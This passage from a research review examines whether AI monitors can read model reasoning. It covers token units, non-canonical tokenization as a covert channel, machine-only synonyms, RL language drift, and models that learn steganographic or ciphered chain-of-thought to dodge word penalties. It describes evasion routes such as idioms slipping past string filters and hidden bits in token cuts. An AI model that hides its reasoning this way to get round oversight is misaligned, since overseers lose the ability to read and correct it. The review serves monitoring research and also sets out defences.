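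"Erasure" is also too strong a word if it suggests that the model has lost the tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that under standard conditions, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no exceptions. So the information about the tokens is still there, even if a linear probe can't easily read it. Recovering it is harder than proving it exists, since the paper's algorithm for reconstructing a prompt needs the activations at every position.

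Erasure doesn't affect a text monitor, which has the original string, but it could affect a monitor that reads activations. A probe trained to spot one telltale token might miss that token at the end of a name. A probe for the whole name should work best at that position and could not work one token earlier.

### How many words have a unit

Kaplan and colleagues tested more directly which words a model puts together from their tokens. They took the activation at the last token of a multi-token word, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a word, and had the model repeat that word. They counted the original word as decoded if the model spelled it out. Most words became decodable after three to five layers, although some took up to 15. Llama-2-7b repeated 64% of the words from the best single layer and 77% from at least one layer.

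The erasure method recovered only 1.6% of multi-token words from the same model. Most of that difference probably comes from the tests, because the erasure method listed only sequences that occurred twice and outranked every overlapping candidate. The 23% is also uncertain, because Llama-2-7b might have no unit for those words, or it might have one that doesn't work when moved to another prompt. Words without a unit pose no special problem for a reader, because the model also has only the written pieces to work with.

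In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B in 14 languages. They found that models often build up a word in stages. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and the model had assembled "Lay" by the first layer and the full name by the fifth. They also compared four smaller Qwen models by adding each model's recovered units to its vocabulary and measuring how many fewer tokens a text then needed. The reduction generally grew with model size, from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, but dipped at 4 billion. Bigger models seem to have more units, but nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

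### From different units to missed meaning

A monitor doesn't necessarily miss what a model represents in units that the monitor doesn't see. With the weights fixed, the unit that the model forms at the end of a word depends only on the text so far. A reader who has that text therefore lacks no information about the unit, and only needs a way to work out the unit from the text. Anyone who reads English can do this for "northeastern".

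A monitor that is a language model also splits the string with its own tokenizer and joins the pieces in its early layers, and it doesn't matter if those pieces differ from the first model's. The process tolerates a good deal of damage to the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7b matched 66% of misspelled words to the correct word in at least one layer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can rebuild between 51% and 97% of the normal tokens from text fed in one character at a time.

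Experiments in which one model uses another's written reasoning also suggest that a reader can get the meaning from the words, whatever units the first model computed in. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models each other's reasoning on 100 medical calculation problems, after removing explicit statements of the answer. Agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to 66%. OpenThinker-7B, a small open model, solved 18% of the problems with no reasoning text and 24% with its own. With text from OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-20B, it solved 44%, about as many as GPT-OSS-20B did with the same text.

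This is indirect evidence about monitoring, because the models had to reach an answer, not judge whether the writer was misbehaving. Sharing reasoning also led them to make the same mistakes. But if differences between models' units often garbled the meaning, one model's reasoning should have been much less useful to another.

A monitor can identify a word but still lack the model's knowledge about it. Earlier research on factual recall found that models gather facts about a subject at its last token, so at the end of "The Space Needle" the activations may also reflect that it is in Seattle. Similarly, a large model might recall an obscure chemical's uses from its name when a small monitor would not. The problem is probably worst when the monitor is much weaker than the model, or when the text is in a language that the monitor learned from little data. Mehta and colleagues' method worked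 less well in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, which they attribute to weaker activations.

Simpler monitors can have more trouble, depending on what they search. A filter that searches the text for "northeastern" will find it however the word is tokenized. A filter that looks up tokens individually won't, because none of the tokens Llama-2-7b uses for the word has a meaning related to direction. A classifier that scores tokens separately and adds up the results has the same weakness. It may have even less useful information in languages other than English. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, and about ten times as many for Odia, another Indian language. Many of these tokens are fragments too small to mean anything alone.

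Phrases also get past string filters. Suppose an agent writes that it will "pull the plug on the logger". A filter for "disable" and "delete" misses this, and adding "plug" would cause false alarms about electrical equipment. Adding the full phrase would work, but someone has to think of it first. A language model that can interpret the idiom would catch it, so developers can fix this problem by using such a model to monitor the text, without access to the agent's activations.

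### Words that people and models understand differently

None of this helps when a word or phrase has a special meaning for the model, because the reader recognises every word but infers the wrong u from x.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an example found by accident. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, and adjusted only that word's vector until using the word to request an answer produced a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word. One suggestion was "lack", which looked unrelated to brevity. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", without the invented word, its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

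Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is a short, ordinary English word, and people misunderstand it because of what the models have learned to associate with it, not because of how many tokens make up a unit. Gemini reacted to the word in the same way as Gemma, so those associations are not unique to Gemma. A second model might therefore respond correctly to such a word where a person would misread it, but it might not be able to tell an overseer what the word means.

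The "lack" example was informal, and the word was unusually effective. Across seven concepts, Gemma's first suggested synonym produced on average only 25% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the invented words. The researchers also put the words in their prompts to the model, and did not observe a model using "lack" in its own reasoning to mean "be brief".

The invented words are closer to a private vocabulary, because the meaning of each is in a single vector inside one model. A monitor that saw such a word in a transcript could guess its meaning only from context. Gemma could describe the words usefully, though it had received no training on such descriptions. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the words with Gemma's longer descriptions, these produced 83% of the intended change on average. But researchers had created the words on purpose, and Gemma could read them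 but not write them.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper, suggests that such mismatches are widespread. It argues that machines and people divide up the world differently, and that we need new words for machine concepts. If so, even a familiar word might only partly match what a model represents when it uses that word. So far the evidence is a handful of cases. For monitoring, it matters more whether training ever changes the meanings of words that models use in their own reasoning, which is a question about the code rather than the size of the units.

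### Models that don't compute with tokens

Byte-level models read and write bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, instead of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three, so byte sequences are much longer than token sequences. Many of these models group neighbouring bytes into patches to save computation. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) describes a design in which an encoder processes the bytes, a large central network called the trunk runs on the patches, and a decoder uses the trunk's output to predict the next byte.

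The designs differ in how they set patch boundaries. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), the early MegaByte model used patches of a fixed size, while the Byte Latent Transformer sets boundaries by how uncertain the next byte is. For instance, the letter "d" is nearly certain after "Golden Gate Bri", but the next byte is much harder to predict after "Bridge ", so a new patch is likely to start there. Newer methods learn the boundaries during training. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results in which byte-level models with uncertainty-based patches outperformed token-based models at a scale of 10²² arithmetic operations.

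Larger units appear even when nobody builds in patches. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that ordinary transformers trained on bytes learned to collect local context at certain positions, much as if a tokenizer had divided the text. Restricting up to a quarter of the middle layers to these positions did not hurt performance. This suggests that units larger than the input symbols come mainly from the structure of language, whether or not the model uses a tokenizer.

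A monitor of a byte-level model still gets the complete text and the exact symbols the model wrote. The model forms its patches internally, from bytes the monitor can also read. In the design above, the trunk's results can return to the encoder only through the bytes the model writes, so the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text still applies. A filter that scores input symbols one by one would be useless, however, because each symbol is now at most a letter.

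Other models, such as Meta's Large Concept Model (2024), predict whole sentences as vectors. An encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, the main network predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into words. The monitor again receives fluent text, but how much it can infer from the text depends on what the model uses as its next input.

If the predicted vector goes straight back into the network, the text is only decoded from it, and the model can continue without the text. Suppose the vector has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, or 16,384 bits. A sentence of 20 tokens, at no more than 17 bits per token, holds at most 340 bits. The model may use little of the vector's capacity, but two vectors could still produce the same sentence and lead to different continuations. A monitor that reads only the text couldn't tell them apart. Coconut has the same problem.

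The alternative is to decode each sentence into words, discard the predicted vector, and encode the words again before the next step. Only what the words express could then influence later sentences. The model could still do a lot of hidden work within a sentence, but a plan spanning several sentences would have to pass through text that the monitor can read.

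## Can the way text is cut into tokens carry information?

There are usually several ways to cut a string into tokens, so a model could in principle use its choice of cut to pass information to its own later steps or to another model. A monitor that receives only the string would miss that information.

The way text is cut into tokens could in theory carry a lot of information, but it is probably a minor risk in practice. Models rarely cut English text in unusual ways, and software can easily detect or remove unusual cuts. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because engineers have good reasons to keep the exact tokens a model wrote.

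### Counting the cuts

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the set of all tokenizations of a string x as

T(x) = {t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x}

Here V* contains every finite sequence of tokens from the vocabulary V, and "decode" joins the tokens' characters back together. The canonical tokenization is one member of this set.

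With a vocabulary of three tokens, {a, b, ab}, the string "ababab" can be cut in eight ways, from ab|ab|ab to a|b|a|b|a|b. No token covers "ba", so each of the three "ab" pairs can independently be one token or two, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cuts. A sender who can choose freely among them can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions, without changing the string. If software decodes the tokens and tokenizes the string again, all eight cuts become ab|ab|ab, leaving one possibility, which conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

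Tokens in a real vocabulary overlap in more complicated ways, but the cuts are still easy to count. The number of ways to cut the first i characters is the sum, over every token that could end at character i, of the number of ways to cut the text before that token. For "ababab" this gives 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8. The number of cuts generally grows exponentially with the length of the text. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of cuts. A choice among 200 cuts could carry more than 7 bits.

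The way text is cut can carry much less information in some languages. In most non-Latin scripts, a token often covers at most one character, so many strings can be cut in only one way. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of their main comparison because the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 already cuts their text almost into single characters.

These capacities are upper limits, and a model that nearly always uses the canonical cut conveys almost no information through its choice of cut. Suppose each token independently had a 0.08% chance of being non-canonical, the highest rate in the audit by Dong and Qin. The positions of the non-canonical tokens would then carry about 0.01 bits per token, or about 9 bits in a 1,000-token answer. A model could send more only by using non-canonical cuts more often or by choosing carefully among many alternatives, and both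 would leave traces in a log of its tokens.

### Models can read unusual cuts

Developers train most models only on canonically tokenized text, so any other cut might confuse them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* with three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks, cutting the prompts either at random or into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages on six benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

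| Model | Languages | Random cut | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B did worse in the second study than in the first, but the benchmarks also differ, so the gap is not purely an effect of language. The better evidence is that, within the second study, scores fell relatively little in English and more in languages that the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. Longer inputs don't explain the drop in scores, most of which remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only unusual cuts about as long as the canonical one. Larger models lost somewhat less. On multilingual mathematics problems, random cuts lowered the 4-billion-parameter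 Qwen3's score by 21% and the 14-billion-parameter version's by 16%.

Models seem to read a word split into unusual tokens as a typing error. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words split this way, and it got 92% right. They then gave it pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split unusually, and asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, not much better than guessing.

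A model can use the cut as a channel, however, only if it responds differently to different cuts of the same string. Robustness to unusual cuts is therefore partly evidence against the channel, but this robustness is incomplete. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B the same programming prompts in different cuts and compared its activations at the last token. The differences shrank during training in every layer but the last, and they didn't vanish in any layer. The cut also affected what the model wrote. With random sampling turned off, some unusual cuts led to correct programs on problems where the canonical cut had failed.

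The way numbers are cut into tokens can affect how accurately a model does arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do when they write 1,000,000, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Grouping from the right lined up the digits by place value, and the model could use that without extra training.

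Splitting an input into tokens in an unusual way can also change how a model's safety training or unlearning (the removal of particular knowledge) applies. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found this effect for unlearning.

### How often models write them

Zheng and colleagues say models are very unlikely to produce non-canonical tokenizations themselves. Models have learned to continue canonically tokenized text, and in these tests their answers used the canonical tokenization even when the prompt did not.

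Models rarely produce non-canonical cuts in English, but they do so more often in other languages. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, had models rewrite or translate short passages from Wikipedia. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rephrased English, 0.2% and 0.7% of their outputs contained a non-canonical cut, compared with 17% for both models when they rephrased Turkish. When they translated into Turkish, the share was 28% for Llama and 44% for Qwen.

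These are shares of outputs, not of tokens, and an output counts if it contains even one odd cut. Chatzi and colleagues proved that, with the usual tokenization methods, a sequence that becomes non-canonical stays non-canonical whatever the model writes next, so longer outputs are more likely to count. The rate also depends heavily on the model. In Dong and Qin's audit of English arithmetic and school mathematics, Qwen3-8B produced one mismatch in about 6,100 outputs. The highest rates came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and much smaller model.

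Once a model has cut a word into tokens in an unusual way, it tends to cut it the same way again. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate longer texts into German and looked at words whose first appearance had a non-canonical cut. In 88% of these cases, every later appearance (up to ten) had the same cut. The simplest explanation is that the model copied its own earlier tokens, though it may also favour that cut for some words. If it was copying, the cut carried information from one step to a later one, and nobody reading the translation could see it. That information is trivial, since it concerns only how to split the word into tokens. The studies measured accidents of this kind and did not test whether a model can learn to put a message in its cuts.

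### What a monitor can see

Printed text doesn't show where it was cut into tokens, so detecting odd cuts requires some record of the original tokens. Even a token count helps. When Chatzi and colleagues ran their tests, the commercial interfaces for GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude disclosed the number of tokens, because customers pay by the token, but not the tokens themselves. If the provider's tokenizer is public, a customer can compare that number with the length of the canonical tokenization. If the two differ, the model must have used another cut. The check fails when a cut moves a boundary without adding or removing a token, as in the "HAVING" example. This was the case for 65 of the 274 mismatched stretches that Dong and Qin found, so a count would miss about a quarter of them.

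Software that has the token numbers can determine exactly whether a sequence is canonical. Vieira and colleagues describe a round-trip test in which software decodes the tokens into text, encodes that text again and compares the result with the original sequence. The sequence is canonical if and only if the two match. With byte-pair encoding, a server can test this as the model writes, because it only has to check each new token against the one before it.

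A monitor's designers would still have to decide how it should respond to a mismatch. If it raised an alarm each time, it would flag about one in six of those Turkish rephrasings, nearly all of them presumably innocent. Existing RL tools that do hold the token numbers tend to ignore differences in how text is cut. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a training framework called Miles, which checks its stored tokens against a freshly built prompt. Between the special markers that separate messages, Miles compares decoded text, so it treats a difference only in the cut as harmless. That is sensible for finding software bugs, but a safety team would need a separate check. Removing odd cuts would usually be easier than interpreting them.

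### What it costs to close the channel

The simplest defence is to tokenize the text again whenever it passes from one turn to the next or from one model to another. Unlike paraphrasing, this leaves every character unchanged, so it can't damage the meaning, but it also can't remove a message hidden in the words. Much agent software already does this by accident, because its interfaces exchange strings and the server rebuilds the prompt from them at each turn. Tokenizing takes little compute, and the main extra computation in deployment comes when the tokens change, because the server can't reuse its cached activations from the first changed token onwards.

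Re-tokenizing between turns doesn't close the channel within a turn, where a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and read its own cuts before any software decodes them. To close it there, the server has to stop the model from writing non-canonical cuts, an approach Chatzi and colleagues call canonical generation. At each step, their algorithm ranks the possible next tokens by probability with random noise added, which amounts to ordinary sampling, and takes the highest-ranked token that keeps the sequence canonical.

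This took almost no extra time. When Qwen2.5-7B translated into German, the time per token rose from 0.018 to 0.019 seconds. The quality score fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and losses on most other tasks were similarly small. The largest loss was in correcting Portuguese spelling with Llama-3.1-8B, where the score fell from 0.81 to 0.72. These comparisons cover only outputs that would otherwise have contained an odd cut, so the average loss over all outputs should be smaller.

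The toy vocabulary shows how such losses arise. Suppose a model is about to write "ab" and starts with the token "a". The sequence a|b is not canonical, so the server forbids "b" as the next token, and the model has to continue with a less likely token, such as a second "a". By contrast, Vieira and colleagues proved that ruling out whole non-canonical sequences, rather than restricting tokens step by step, makes the model fit real tokenized text better. The gain is −log₂ Z bits per text, where Z is the probability that the unrestricted model writes a canonical sequence. If Z is 95%, the gain is 0.07 bits.

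RL makes the problem harder. The trainer raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the model sampled, but if it receives only text and tokenizes it again, it may adjust tokens the model never wrote. vLLM's post links such mismatches to unstable training. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) advises engineers to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", and the training system in *ProRL Agent* (2026) follows this rule by passing token IDs unchanged from generation to training. This removes an accidental defence that passing text provided, because odd cuts now stay in the training data exactly as the model wrote them. If odd cuts ever helped a model score well, this training could reinforce them.

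Keeping the original tokens also saves compute. According to LMSYS, a typical coding task takes 30 to 50 turns, and training on all of them as one joined sequence takes about a tenth of the compute of training on each turn separately. The turns can be joined only if each prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the turns before it. A developer who re-tokenizes between turns can't fix this afterwards by restoring the original tokens, because the model wrote its next response after reading the re-tokenized prompt (*Agent Lightning v1.0*, 2026).

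It is less clear how much a mismatch harms the model. Dong and Qin calculated two training updates for Qwen2.5-0.5B from the same batch of eight answers to addition problems. One update used the original tokens, and the other used a version with about one token in 25 split in two. The text and rewards were identical. The difference between the two updates was 0.556 times the difference between updates from two different batches. That is a large effect for a change invisible to readers, but ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens.

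They also ran longer training on school mathematics problems, using a fixed set of answers, and split a tenth of the tokens in one version. Training on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs of runs. The average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The effect on final accuracy could therefore be zero, even with tokens split at more than 100 times the highest natural rate. Some of the instability that engineers attribute to re-tokenizing may instead come from changes to the text, which the same pipelines often make. In all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed, software that parsed a tool call and wrote it out again altered the text.

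Canonical generation could work for both training and monitoring. If the model can write only canonical cuts, re-tokenizing unchanged text gives back the sampled tokens and does no harm, and the cut carries no extra information. The trainer would have to apply the same restriction when it calculates each token's probability, or it would introduce a new mismatch. Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on finished models, not during RL, so its effect on training is still unknown.

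## Can models reason in text that a reader cannot follow?

Software can control how a text is split into tokens, but not what the words mean to the model that wrote them. A model could start to use encoded reasoning, which is reasoning that it needs but a reader can't follow. This could happen if its language drifts during reinforcement learning (RL), if a penalty on certain words leads it to use others, or if someone tells it to use a cipher.

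Models can learn simple codes, and at least one recent frontier model can use one after seeing a few examples. It is much less clear whether ordinary training has given any deployed model a code it relies on. Deployed models do sometimes write very strange text, but that text may be of no use to the model.

### Telling a code from noise

Whether a reader can follow a text depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some ask people whether they can interpret the reasoning, and others measure how well a weak model can use it to reject bad answers.

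Researchers also have to show that the model needs the text. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, do this by changing the reasoning and measuring how likely the model still is to give its original answer. Their simplest test deletes the reasoning. If p is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and q the probability without it, then

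necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score near 1 means the model needed the text, and a score near 0 means it didn't. If deleting the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. A fall from 99% to 90% still scores 0.83, because the formula compares logarithms. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the model would get the answer wrong without the text.

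Deleting the reasoning text can't show that its content matters, because each extra token gives a model another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that meaningless filler tokens raised the accuracy of some frontier models by up to 13 percentage points. Liu and colleagues therefore also replace the reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. If the answer stays just as likely, the model was using the extra positions, not the content.

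Encoded reasoning should fail both tests just as plain reasoning does, because the model needs the content in either case. To tell the two kinds of reasoning apart, Liu and colleagues add a test that rewords the text.

The researchers tried the tests on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, that they had trained to reason in code, to ignore its written reasoning, or to justify an answer it already had. The three puzzles they used are hard to solve without writing. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, got at most 18% right without reasoning and at least 92% with it. Each test detected the behaviour it was designed for, but the signals appeared at different points in training, and the one for encoded reasoning tended to fade later. The researchers also found it hard to train a model to reason in code without losing accuracy. Their comparison assumes that the original OLMo model doesn't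 have these problems, so it would miss any that it already had.

### Strange words in deployed models

OpenAI's GPT-5 has used ordinary words in odd ways, as the earlier o3 did in the passage that Anwar and colleagues reproduced. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints part of a GPT-5 reasoning trace from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The excerpt contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" just before GPT-5 turns to its final code. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) mentions that GPT-5 has also used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason.

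A transcript alone can't show whether a model needs such words. Testing this requires replacing a word like "illusions" in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. The replacement should change what the model does next if "illusions" stood for something specific, but not if it is a verbal tic. OpenAI can run this test far more easily than outsiders can.

Text that a reader cannot follow may be only a habit, since RL can evidently teach a model to favour certain words that do nothing for it. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with RL, the model developed strong preferences for particular filler tokens, but the training produced no benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

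Sullivan and Koller also describe a more worrying result from Jose (2025), who found unreadable stretches inside otherwise sensible reasoning by frontier models. Performance fell considerably when Jose removed those stretches. This deletion test makes it less likely that the stretches are pure waste. But they could still have been acting as filler, or removing them could have left the models with text unlike anything they would have written. Replacing each stretch with nonsense of the same length would help distinguish these explanations from a real code.

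Mixing languages is a milder case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained with RL, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, but someone who reads both languages could have followed it. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers made the text more readable by penalising the mixing, but this reduced performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that the model's mixing should count as drift.

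### Does RL make drift unavoidable?

Korbak and colleagues argued informally that rewarding only the answer gives a model no particular reason to stay legible. Sullivan and Koller turn this into mathematics. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) ]

Here P(· | x) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit that distribution. E is the average over prompts.

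Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a limit under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, but no limit under RL that rewards only correct answers. Under such RL, a model could write the least human-like string available before every answer and still get full reward, as long as the answer was right. They state that the proof shows only that RL permits this drift, not that RL will cause it, and they cite earlier work suggesting that RL tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

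Their third theorem has more alarming implications. It states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that developers must accept growing drift to keep advancing with RL. The theorem is correct, but their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, which greatly weakens the conclusion.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model makes fewer mistakes, but before each answer it writes exactly what people write before that same answer. Its drift is 0.37 if it errs once in a thousand attempts, 1.06 if it errs once in a million, and infinite if it never errs. Even then, every line of its reasoning is ordinary human prose, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must become harder to read as it improves.

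Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept human reasoning on a problem that people nearly always get wrong, and changed only the answer, it would be giving the old words a new meaning. That is true, but a model can also find a correct argument that few people would have thought of and write it in words that anyone can read.

Their experiments are better evidence about legibility. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems, using either RL or imitation of worked solutions. They then cut off each model's reasoning at ten different points and had three other small models guess, without seeing the problem, what answer the reasoning would reach.

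| Model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after imitation | Could readers follow the RL text as well? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | No |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | Yes |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, but it often kept writing after its answer and generated further questions. About two thirds of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any problems at first and had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of finding new behaviour, so it will be worst on tasks at the frontier.

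That is plausible, but three models and one dataset are weak evidence for it. The RL versions of Llama and Gemma were also poor at mathematics, and bad reasoning is hard to follow. The gap remained when the researchers compared them with imitation-trained versions of about the same accuracy, which partly addresses this problem. Still, their example of drift is a Llama model that confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which looks more like a mistake than a private meaning.

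Sullivan and Koller also found that the models used the reasoning they wrote, since swapping in different reasoning made the original answer less likely. Llama and Gemma models from separate RL runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs. The researchers take this to mean that each RL run changed the models' writing in a different way, so that even a monitor trained on the same tasks might not understand the model it watches. Careless writing could produce the same result without any private language, and none of these small models wrote anything as strange as the GPT-5 fragments.

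### Penalising words in the reasoning

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalises unwanted words in a model's chain of thought (CoT). They rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted a penalty whenever a forbidden string appeared in the reasoning. The monitor was a plain text search.

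In one task, Qwen2.5-3B had to multiply two numbers. When the researchers penalised the asterisk, the model wrote "times". They banned "times" and several related words, and it switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. After they banned about 70 expressions, it used a slightly different asterisk character that was not on their list. Each replacement had the same meaning, and any mathematician could read it.

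In the coin-flip task, the model had no such synonyms. It was told which side a coin showed at first and whether each flip landed on the same side as the one before. It had to name the final side without writing "Heads", "Tails" or their initials. In successful runs, it used two other letters with no obvious connection to either side.

To check whether these letters mattered, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the reasoning themselves and let the model continue, on 320 problems.

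| Start of the reasoning | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written by the model | 98% |
| Neutral label for the first flip | 98% |
| Label plus one code letter | 56% |
| Label plus the other code letter | 55% |

A fixed letter should be wrong about half the time, so a model that relied on that letter would score close to 50%, and this one nearly did. The neutral label did not lower accuracy, so the interference itself did not cause the drop. This is much stronger evidence than a deletion test, because it shows that the model read a particular meaning from a particular letter. Skaf and colleagues ran the test only on the coin-flip task.

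They examined generalisation with a third task, in which a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed. They penalised the model for using the characters' names. It began to replace them with nicknames, initials, neutral nouns and other terms, and did the same with names that had never appeared in training. Its scores dipped when it avoided names almost completely, then recovered as it used replacements more often and returned to using some real names.

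So the model had learned to avoid names in general rather than just memorising a list of substitutes. It is less clear how well the substitutes worked as a code. Researchers labelled them by hand, and in some of the published examples the model seems confused. In one, it decides that a character's name in the question is a typo and answers about someone else. The model could also do the task reasonably well before training, and nobody tested whether changing a replacement name changed the answer.

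Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning in these experiments stayed legible. The models avoided the flagged words, but a person would understand "times" or a nickname, and could probably work out the coin-flip letters from a few examples. Elsewhere in their paper, Schulz and colleagues cite the work as a demonstration of encoded reasoning, which they define as illegible. Both descriptions are defensible, because the text search that produced the penalty could not detect the reasoning, while a person could follow it fairly easily. Skaf and colleagues acknowledge that a text search is much simpler than the monitors developers would use.

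Models also had trouble finding an arbitrary code. Only one of three coin-flip runs in the main experiment reached a high reward, after extensive tuning to encourage exploration. A model learned faster when the researchers suggested a code in the prompt or added examples of successful coded answers to its training. Skaf and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that current models rarely find a strict code on their own.

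Prompts can also accidentally steer a model towards a code. In an early version of the story task, the instructions asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model learned to avoid the penalty by writing names in lower case too. The researchers then removed the instruction.

Their main worry is that a harmless penalty, for instance on swearing, could teach a model to conceal dangerous plans later. The results don't show this, because the unseen names were the same kind of word in the same kind of story, and replacing them served no further purpose. But the experiments do give developers a good reason not to penalise the CoT, since the penalties removed the words without changing the behaviour.

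### Telling a model to use a code

A model that is told how to use a code doesn't have to invent one, but it still has to reason in it. In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), Guo and colleagues tested whether models can do this with ciphers. *Rashid* (2026), a study that uses enciphered text to examine how models learn languages, summarises their finding that models could not consistently reason in simple ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet, even when given the rules.

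Fang and Marks had the same difficulty when they tried to get four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3-70B, to reason in ROT-13, a well-known cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. None of the four could do so legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, could.

Models seem to read unusual text more easily than they reason in it. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a method in which models compress a passage into a dense mixture of abbreviations and symbols. People struggle to read the result, but models can still answer questions from it and recover details. A monitor that is itself a language model may therefore be able to follow text that its human overseers can't.

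Schulz and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of ciphered reasoning on 2026 models. Eight frontier models, with their normal reasoning switched off, had to track a ball hidden under one of five cups through ten moves. They could write only in an unexplained vocabulary, which they used to record the ball's position after each move. Theory suggests that a transformer can't track the ball through a long enough sequence without writing, although ten moves may not be long enough. Only GPT-5.5 did better with this vocabulary than with no written reasoning, and it needed a few worked examples first.

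Training makes this much easier. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on correct examples, and each model's coded record was at least 95% accurate within 200 training steps. With RL, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to keep such a record almost immediately, but in the same experiment it never reliably learned to hide one in ordinary-looking answers.

The RL result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the task had only two states and five steps, and the researchers say models can nearly solve this kind of problem without writing anything. Qwen could have worked out the states internally and then written them down in coded text. The ball game is a better test, but it still needs only five symbols. Planning a cyberattack in coded text would take a vocabulary for files, passwords, people and reasons, and the model would have to keep using it correctly for thousands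 of tokens.

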